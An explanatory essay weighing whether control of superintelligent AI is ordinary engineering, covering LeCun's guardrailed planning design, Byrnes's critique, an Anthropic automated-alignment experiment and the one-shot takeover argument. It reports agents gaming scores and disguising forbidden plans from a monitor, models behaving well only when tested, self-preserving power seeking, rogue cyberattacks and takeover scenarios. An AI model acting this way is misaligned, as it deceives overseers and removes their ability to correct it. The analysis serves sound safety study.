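# Whether controlling superintelligent AI is an engineering problem, and how institutions could detect and stop misaligned systems

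## The question and the terms it uses

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how to ensure that a machine that outperforms people does what they want, and how to stop it if it doesn't. Researchers disagree about what sort of problem this is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, compares it with aviation. "It took decades for airliners to become super safe", he said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, and he expects careful engineering to make intelligent machines safe too. He was chief AI scientist at Meta at the time of the interview and is now executive chairman of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default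 lose control of it, with humanity's survival at stake (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Engineers can study a plane crash afterward, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's account nobody would survive the first failure to control a superintelligence.

Superintelligence here means an AI system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In chess, the program Stockfish will beat any human player, and a spectator can be sure of the result without foreseeing a single move. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in medicine, law, programming and military planning. There is no agreement that any such system exists. Writers also define the term differently. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) uses it for any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, while others reserve it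 for machines far beyond that level. The difference matters because a method that works on a system slightly better than its overseers might well fail on one that is far better.

Most of the worry concerns agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. For example, a program that searches for flights, compares prices, pays with the user's card and emails the itinerary is an agent, and its user may not see the steps in between. A chatbot that recommends a hotel is not an agent, because it only produces text.

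### How developers train a model

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is useless. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of one in a thousand. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make "Paris" more or less likely, then adjusts the weight slightly to make "Paris" more likely. After billions of these corrections on different pieces of text, the model answers sensibly, although nobody chose the value of any weight.

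Developers then train the model further by scoring what it produces. People may mark the answers they prefer, or a computer may check whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers can also give a model written instructions, but how reliably it follows them also depends on training. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare the process to growing a plant, where the gardener supplies water, soil and light without needing to know much about DNA. In ordinary software, a programmer can look for the line of code that causes a fault, but there is no such line when a model flatters its users or invents sources, so the developer has to change the training and test again.

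Weights also matter because they are stored as a file, which can be copied. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on suitable hardware, even if the original file is deleted.

### Misalignment, rogue systems and loss of control

Training of this kind rewards what developers can score, which may differ from what they want. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, points out that people want companies to supply useful goods without doing harm. That is hard to put into an enforceable order, so the law lets companies maximise profit within certain rules, and some of them pollute and pay the fine.

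A rogue system is an AI system that acts on its own against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways that could do serious harm. The human equivalent in banking is the rogue trader, an employee who makes large unauthorised bets with the firm's money. Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" more narrowly, as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. The broader definition is more useful for asking what institutions can detect, because it includes cases that people survive and can examine, such as the unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models that AP mentions.

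Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only with extreme harm or expense. For example, a town that runs its hospital, water supply and payments through one computer system can switch it off, but would be very reluctant to because doing so would disrupt all three services.

Someone might build a rogue system on purpose. Bengio thinks this is the fastest route to one, because once the recipe is public and the hardware is affordable, a single person with murderous aims could be enough. A rogue system could also arise by accident. The usual explanation involves instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. For example, almost any long task goes better with more computing power and worse if somebody switches the machine off halfway. Bengio calls these accidental routes broader and less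 well understood than the deliberate one. He names likely settings for them, such as armies that want agents for cyberwar and companies competing for market share, both of which have reasons to give AI systems more autonomy. Deliberate and accidental cases call for different remedies, because better design may prevent accidents but does little to stop a person who has the model's weights and intends harm.

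### Control, and the means of exercising it

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines control as "monitoring a system after it has been created" and stepping in when necessary to keep its behaviour as people want it. Control often works as a feedback loop, in which each observation guides the next correction, as when a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. The paper defines alignment separately, as creating or modifying an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. Song and colleagues claim no special authority for these definitions, but the distinction is worth keeping because everyday talk of "controlling" AI covers both. Someone may doubt that people could control a superintelligence in this narrower sense and still hope to build one that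 doesn't need to be controlled.

A guardrail is a constraint built into or around a system to rule out certain actions, as a cash machine's daily limit prevents someone from emptying an account in an afternoon. LeCun wants guardrails built into the system. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks, describes systems that pursue set objectives within such guardrails and are safe by construction. Other guardrails sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Song and colleagues use that filter to show that where design ends and control begins depends on what one counts as part of the system.

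Once an AI system is running, institutions can try to see what it does (monitoring), check whether it is safe (auditing) and stop it (shutdown). Any of these can fail while the others work. In a house with a gas boiler, a yearly inspection in March will miss a leak that starts in November, and a carbon monoxide alarm is of limited use if the family cannot find the shutoff valve. American politicians were arguing about several of these tools at the end of 2026. AP describes a voluntary accord that Donald Trump and the heads of large technology companies signed in September, under which internal and external auditors assess safety. It also reports that some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch".

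### Three meanings of "an engineering problem"

LeCun told TIME that making AI safe is "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve". "Engineering problem" could mean at least three things here. It may mean people can solve the problem by design, testing and correction, without new science. It may mean the problem is technical rather than political, so a working design largely settles it. Or it may mean engineers can safely learn from failure, as they do with toasters and most software.

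Aviation fits only some of this. Design, testing and correction did make airliners reliable, but TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer pointing out that thousands of passengers died along the way. People could learn from failures in aviation because each failure was limited, but that did not make the process safe. The work was not purely technical either. Digital Watch reports that LeCun credits regulation along with careful engineering, so it would be unfair to attribute the "not political" reading to him. He does claim that design and testing will be enough, but he also says that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. It is not obvious whether finding one would count as engineering or as new science.

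Bengio is hopeful about the technical part of the problem but rejects the idea that the problem is only technical. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had grown more optimistic, after a time when he felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He had already argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence would not tell us how to prevent other people from building dangerous ones. Song and colleagues similarly call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI.

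One can also accept that a task is entirely engineering and deny that anyone can learn it by failing. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) uses space probes to make this point. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was leaking fuel and oxidiser vapour that built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months, and nobody could reach the probe to repair it after launch. The essay concedes that NASA survived to launch other probes. The analogy shows that good engineering can still leave only one attempt at a given mission, but it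 cannot show that superintelligence is such a mission.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject more of the phrase "engineering problem" than anyone else here. They argue that AI research has never produced an understanding of how intelligence works, so there is too little knowledge to guide design and testing. They propose a political remedy, which is collective action to stop before anyone builds superintelligence.

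### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

- Can people correct a serious failure? LeCun's comparison assumes that engineers will still be in charge after the early accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think a bad enough accident would take away the means of correction.
- Can a weaker overseer control a stronger system? Nat Purser, of an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. That describes a trend in present systems and leaves open whether the difficulty has a limit.
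- Does rogue behaviour arise when nobody intends it? LeCun says that the desire to dominate belongs to social, hierarchical species and has no connection with intelligence. Orangutans, he says, are clever and have no wish to rule anyone. Bengio's argument needs no such wish, since control over one's surroundings helps with nearly any goal.
- Can institutions act in time? A country might have sound methods of control and still adopt them too late, and AP describes a Congress whose incremental pace is struggling to keep up with the technology.

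### How capable systems were in late 2026

These questions are mostly about machines that do not exist, so it matters how far off those machines are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person and finds the longest ones that models can complete. The title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to press figures from the update, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best read as approximate.

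Results in the same update were much weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may be part of the reason, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

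Records of everyday work also give a more modest picture of AI's abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate varied widely by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from company data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a point about the current level of ability, since benchmarks favour tidy tasks with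 checkable answers. But OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so the records of everyday work also show improvement.

AI may also be speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic, another frontier developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's findings that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that human researchers still control the process. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's estimate of the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the gain comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the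 public report, so outside readers have to rely largely on METR's word for it.

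## The case that control is ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun expects AI developers to make their systems safe the way engineers make jets safe. Engineers run a new engine on a test stand, fly it without passengers, see what breaks and redesign it. He told TIME that Yudkowsky's scenario, in which someone switches on a slightly flawed superintelligence and it takes over the world, is like a 1960 plan to build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it, which nobody would do. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he says, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, a long list of imagined disasters is little evidence of whether experts can prevent them.

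LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided there are proper safety standards. He argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress would let engineers make their mistakes on weaker machines first. But gradual progress can still be fast. At the pace METR reports, AI engineers would get a few months with each generation, whereas airliner engineers had decades.

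He also sees no reason for a clever machine to resist correction. Besides the orangutans, he points to people, where the most intelligent are mostly not the ones who want to lead. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he compared future AI systems to research students who may be cleverer than their professor. People will still choose what the systems work on, he said, and "we will still be their boss". He likewise blames the unauthorised attacks by AI agents in 2026 on badly designed sandboxes and calls them "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

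The passenger deaths in TIME's editorial note count against this comparison. Manufacturers tested airliners before airlines sold tickets, but some faults appeared only in service, so the early decades of commercial flight were part of the testing. The history of the jet therefore gives no reason to expect that engineers could make AI safe without serious accidents.

Superintelligence also differs from the jet engine because it has no design yet, while jet engineers had an engine to improve. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun calls it "still a scientific question" that needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. The engineering he describes therefore cannot begin in earnest until the science produces something to work on, though he has a sketch of what that might be.

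### How his objective-driven design works

LeCun does not expect language models to become superintelligent, and he thinks the way they produce answers makes them hard to trust. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, without searching for one that meets a stated requirement. Developers can train it on common questions, but there are always many unusual ones on which it may produce nonsense.

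LeCun's alternative comes from a 2022 paper, which Wollowski (2024) summarises under the same title, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun wants machines that can plan and "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules, and the slides of a talk by LeCun (2022) explain what each one does. In a later talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) called systems of this kind "Objective-Driven AI".

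Suppose the machine is a robot that carries medicines along a hospital corridor. It would plan a trip as follows.

1. The perception module turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world, such as where the robot is and where people are walking.
2. The world model takes that state and an action the robot might take, and predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back in gives a forecast several steps long.
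3. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls "discomfort". For this robot, it might go up with delay and battery use.
4. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, leaving out any sequence that would break a guardrail.

The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the rest for the task at hand. The actor doesn't have to try every possible plan. Meta AI explains that the modules are differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and improve a plan step by step.

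In symbols, the planning step is to choose the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and g(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every predicted state.

Here s₀ is the current state as perception estimates it, aₜ is the action at step t, and n is the number of steps in the plan. The world model f predicts the states s₁ to sₙ, and C is the cost of a state. The function g measures how far a state violates a guardrail, so a value of zero or less means the state complies. A machine with several guardrails has a separate g for each, and a plan must satisfy all of them.

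If the system only applied a penalty to plans that pass close to people, the robot might still choose such a plan to save a minute. A guardrail rules out the plan, however much time it would save. This is what LeCun means when he says that such a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails.

### When the prediction is wrong

The guarantee applies to what the machine predicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, so that g is 0.5 minus the distance to the nearest person. The quickest route scores 10, where lower is better, but its predicted clearance is only 0.4 metres, so the robot rejects it. A second route scores 12 with a predicted clearance of 0.7 metres, and a third scores 18 with 1.2 metres. The robot takes the second. But an error in the world model's estimate of a nurse's walking speed has put the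 predicted clearance off by 0.4 metres. The true clearance is 0.3 metres, which breaks the limit even though the predicted clearance met it.

If tests show prediction errors of up to 0.4 metres, engineers can require a predicted clearance of 0.9 metres, and the robot will take the slower third route. They can also make it replan every fraction of a second as the nurse moves. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, so engineers could require a wider margin wherever the model is unsure. This is the most convincing part of his case, because engineers can measure the error in metres and allow for it.

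The method gets harder to apply as the rule gets vaguer. "Do not deceive the patients", for example, involves no distance to measure. LeCun's world model also deliberately omits details, since nobody can predict everything, and a guardrail cannot check a detail the model omits. He told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people think because it resembles designing laws. But laws are an awkward precedent, because the companies in Bengio's example are subject to them and still pollute and pay the fine. Courts can also decide what a law meant after the event, whereas a planning machine needs the answer before it acts.

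### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

Even a perfect guardrail only removes plans, and the cost module determines which of the remaining plans the machine carries out. Steven Byrnes, a full-time AI safety researcher, directs his criticism at this module. In Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he collects every specific detail LeCun's paper gives about the module's fixed part, the intrinsic cost. Developers would write it in advance, and the machine could never alter it. It would act as a set of innate drives, with terms for something like pain, hunger and curiosity, and others that make human company and human joy rewarding. A second part, the critic, would learn to predict future intrinsic cost.

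Byrnes thinks the selfish terms would cause trouble. If the machine is penalized for a low battery and people might decide not to recharge it, plans that secure its own power supply will score well, including plans that manipulate people. Removing hunger from the list doesn't solve the problem, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same instrumental goals.

His more original point is about the kind terms, which LeCun's paper describes in only a few phrases. Byrnes admittedly guesses at how an engineer might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy. A neural network would learn to predict these ratings, and the engineers would then freeze it inside the cost module. If the machine strapped people to beds and gave them heroin, and they deliriously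 thanked it again and again, the network might give the scene the highest ratings for joy, company and praise.

One could add that scene to the training data, but a capable planner can bring about scenes unlike any of the ordinary ones the network learned from. The 0.4-metre error in the corridor was bad luck, whereas in Byrnes's case the planner searches for the best-scoring plan, and that search favours plans whose cost the network underestimates, much as an auction tends to go to the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. The critic can make a similar mistake when it judges an unfamiliar plan. Byrnes notes that making neural networks reliable against inputs chosen to fool them is an unsolved problem.

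A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that he had some details wrong. The commenter said that in LeCun's design, the cost module would receive the world model's processed description of a scene instead of raw video. Other networks might translate that description into text people can read, and developers could keep the world model changing slowly enough for people to keep up. Byrnes answered that this might ease one of the two problems he had raised but wouldn't remove it. People would then have to label internal descriptions they may not understand, and a frozen module would have to use the output of a world model that keeps learning.

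Byrnes himself gives what is probably the best reply on LeCun's behalf. The paper is a sketch that asks for comments, and every module in it will be harder to build than a few paragraphs suggest. Engineers could build a weak version of the cost module, watch it go wrong and revise it, as they would with any other part. A solution probably exists, since human brains contain something that makes most people kind some of the time. Byrnes estimates that this mechanism would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, although nobody knows what those lines are.

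He accepts much of that but objects to the order of work. If researchers finish the world model and the planner first, they may publish a recipe for a capable but callous machine before anyone knows how to build a kind one. He would therefore halt the rest of the programme until someone has solved that problem. A halt is a lot to ask while the machines are weak and a bad cost function does little harm, and LeCun's method of gradual refinement seems adequate at that stage. But the method includes no way to tell when that stage has ended. LeCun's design gives the machine's goals a known location, which language models lack, but LeCun has yet to show what those goals should be.

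### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope base their optimism on the language models that LeCun thinks are a dead end. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope won a $50,000 essay prize in 2023 for criticising the hypothesis that AI will suddenly become more capable and depart from human values. He and Belrose then wrote the essay "AI is easy to control", in which they estimate the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1 per cent. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay's main arguments and disputes several.

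Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and most children still turn out reasonably well. Developers can read every weight in a model and calculate how to change each one to get the behaviour they want. Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning a murder, the part of the network holding the plan would not improve the model's score, so training would tend to take that part apart and reuse it for something that did. Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists cannot do with people.

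Critics answer that developers can have full access to a model's weights without understanding them. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* counts this access as a reason for hope, but the slow pace of research into what the weights mean as a reason for doubt. Byrnes argues that if an airliner tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can soon work out why, but that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" instead of "banana". This only partly answers Belrose and Pope, whose argument requires that developers can change a model's behaviour, not necessarily that they can explain it. A better objection is that training corrects only what affects the score. A model that behaves well because it has good aims can get the same score as one that behaves well because it expects a test, in which case training does not favour the first.

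Byrnes mainly objects that the essay relies on how language models happen to work. A machine that keeps learning while it thinks, as people do, would be slightly different after each experiment, so nobody could repeat an experiment exactly. If future AI is trained much as language models are now, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, along with many pessimistic claims. Belrose has replied that the argument holds for any system whose developers adjust its weights directly. Even so, someone who accepts LeCun's view that superintelligence will need a different design cannot simply count the good behaviour of language models as evidence that a machine with that design will behave well.

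### Automated safety research at Anthropic

The best evidence that alignment can sometimes advance by ordinary building and testing is an experiment at Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on mitigating ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request).

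For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes to a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the other four to read, then tried again.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

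(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model's honesty score rises from 0.40 to 0.85, for example, the method has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.60, or 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine these shares across the three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents to check that the improvement carried over to a test not used in training.

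It did so for all ten failures, and the gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap was closed, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a program that stages conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

They also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 per cent, but that contrast overstates the agents' advantage. Anthropic also reports a much narrower lead, with the agents' best method for deception beating the best human proposal by 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw a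 score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is perhaps more informative, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

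In nearly all of this work, a strong model improved much weaker ones, but controlling a superintelligence would require the reverse. In one early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 against 156 on an index of general ability). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on alignment, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and Petri was used both to set the target and to produce the final score, so it was no longer an independent check. We can also infer little about the gap between people and a superintelligence from a two-point gap between present-day models.

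The result also covers only some kinds of failure. The blog version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper confines the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The agent works by improving a benchmark score, so the method does not reach failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Unmeasured failures are a practical worry, since Anthropic admitted after security incidents involving its own models that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

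*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that no benchmark can settle the most important safety judgements, such as what an honesty test on one model implies about a more capable one. The paper argues that automated research could make these judgements worse, because agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Agents with the same weights may also make the same errors, so a hundred agreeing reports could be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

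Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also question whether trial and error is possible. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. That mistake only wasted some effort, but a mistaken assessment that a powerful AI system is safe could lead a developer to release it before anyone finds the error.

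## The case that the first serious failure could not be corrected

Engineers can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change the machine afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares build their case on this condition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that trial and error works. Some early aviators died jumping off hilltops, but others eventually designed a plane they could control. Adler stresses, in a review with the same title as the book, that they think people could solve alignment in the same way, given enough attempts. Yudkowsky's list of dangers in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) likewise covers only what people are not on course to solve "on the first critical try". He doesn't claim there that alignment is impossible in principle.

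Until a misaligned system can overpower its developers, it can do only limited harm and they can retrain it. Once it can overpower them, it could prevent retraining, and it would have a reason to, since keeping its current goals would help it achieve them. Yudkowsky and Soares write, in a passage that Adler quotes, that ideas and theories "can only be tested before the gap" between these two periods, but have to work after it.

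Thousands of successful tests on weaker AI systems might not help much, since a weak system may behave well only because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving. Similarly, a club treasurer's ten years of honest accounts with $50 of petty cash tell the members little about what he would do with $5 million. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, raises the possibility that weaker systems avoid thinking about seizing power simply because it wouldn't get them what they want. The first system able to succeed could then also be the first to scheme seriously. The essay's case doesn't depend on this possibility.

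One reply is that developers could detect the misalignment early and switch the system off before it escapes. Adler answers that detection would then have to work on the first try that matters. He is torn, because he feels an extra safeguard should add some protection. It probably does if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, but a system clever enough to defeat one may also defeat the rest.

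If a system is strong enough to stop people from correcting it, its failures are irreversible, and nobody can safely test it by letting it fail. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a lay reader finds it hard to believe that one technology could be untestable, irreversible, opaque and suddenly catastrophic all at once, but the first two properties have the same cause.

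### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with other kinds of engineering in which early mistakes have serious consequences. Space probes fit their argument because tests on Earth can miss a condition of the real mission, as happened with the Mars Observer, and nobody can reach the probe to repair it. But Adler points out that a space agency can try again with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars. A probe also goes from the laboratory to Mars in one step, while AI developers build many models of intermediate strength.

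Nuclear reactors are a better comparison for the idea of a threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.99 further splits on average, the reaction dies away, but at 1.01 it grows about 2.7-fold over 100 rounds, each lasting a small fraction of a second. A small change can therefore turn a stable machine into a runaway one. Nuclear engineers know exactly where this threshold lies, but Adler notes that nobody knows where the equivalent is for AI or how close current models are to it. That makes AI harder, although it may be easier in another respect, since nobody has shown that AI has a threshold that sharp. Reactor accidents have also been survivable, and after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, engineers modified the other reactors of the same type.

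A bridge with one weak bolt may stand for decades, but in computer security an opponent searches for the weak point. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, argues that AI safety is similar because a system smarter than its designers may find unforeseen ways around their precautions. A low rate of accidental faults would then be little comfort. Peter Wildeford, whose summary of the book appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, likens the task to coaching a high school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first try. However, companies usually survive a break-in and repair the flaw. Hackers have also already decided to attack, whereas critics of the book dispute that a superintelligence would work against its makers at all.

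### How many failures, and how many are final

Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Suppose engineers must learn from n failures before a technology is reliable, and each failure has a chance p of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n is 100 and p is 1 per cent, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If p is 0.01 per cent, it is about 99 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured n or p for AI.

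| Failures needed | 1% unrecoverable | 0.1% unrecoverable | 0.01% unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If engineers need n failures to learn how to control AI, and each has a small chance p of being unrecoverable, the overall risk of disaster depends almost entirely on n times p. Needing ten times as many failures is therefore about as bad as each failure being ten times as likely to be unrecoverable. Someone who accepts LeCun's comparison with jets can admit that engineers will need many failures, as long as hardly any are unrecoverable. A pessimist can think that AI engineers learn quickly and still expect disaster if p is high.

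The formula uses the same p for every failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. On their account, p is close to zero for weak systems and close to one for a misaligned superintelligence. The risk then depends on how many lessons engineers can learn only from strong systems. If they can learn all 100 lessons on weak systems at no risk, there is no risk of a final failure. If they can learn only 95 that way, and the last five come from systems whose failures are each 10 per cent likely to be final, the chance of avoiding a final failure is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

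### The reply from gradual progress

Many AI safety researchers think that engineers can learn most of those lessons early. In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on a sharp break between present systems and superintelligence, which they barely defend. AI has improved quickly but fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier points out that it has already spent plenty of time between the two.

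Her example of an early failure is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced jealous outbursts after failing to break up a reporter's marriage. The failure was embarrassing but survivable, and developers found ways to prevent most repeats. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and behaviour that hostile was extremely rare.

Collier also doubts that intelligence alone would be enough for an AI to take over the world. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says that biologists she consulted were very sceptical of the bioengineering in the book's fictional takeover, because it would need many slow rounds of physical experiments. There could be a wide range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity on their own. People could still respond to a serious failure in that range. Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic whom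 Adler quotes, similarly expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory at some point and spread across the internet, but he doubts that it could cause human extinction.

The world may also have changed by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* distinguishes the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built in a world like today's from the claim that it would do so whenever it is built. If weaker AI systems have improved computer security or safety research by then, for instance, the second claim could be false even if the first is true.

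*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that work on weak systems is useful but insufficient. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and had time for only one attempt to deflect it, experience with earlier spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, people who stop a weak AI's attempt to seize power learn something, but they gain no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

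Collier objects that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, because it defines the dangerous system as one that can take over. She has a point. By definition, there is a first system that could succeed, but it may differ very little from the last one that could not. If so, a safeguard that worked on the earlier system would have a good chance of working on the later one. It might still fail, just as the treasurer might stop being honest once the sum is large enough, even if the club raises it one dollar at a time. Gradual growth in ability therefore makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

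Collier objects to the book's certainty. She thinks people "might be fine" because progress will be gradual, but she would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

### Whether AI systems could check one another

If progress is gradual, several developers may have systems of similar strength, so a rogue system would face capable opponents. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems of comparable intelligence should help counter a rogue one. He worries more about a new algorithm that suddenly makes one system much stronger than the others, leaving no comparable system to oppose it.

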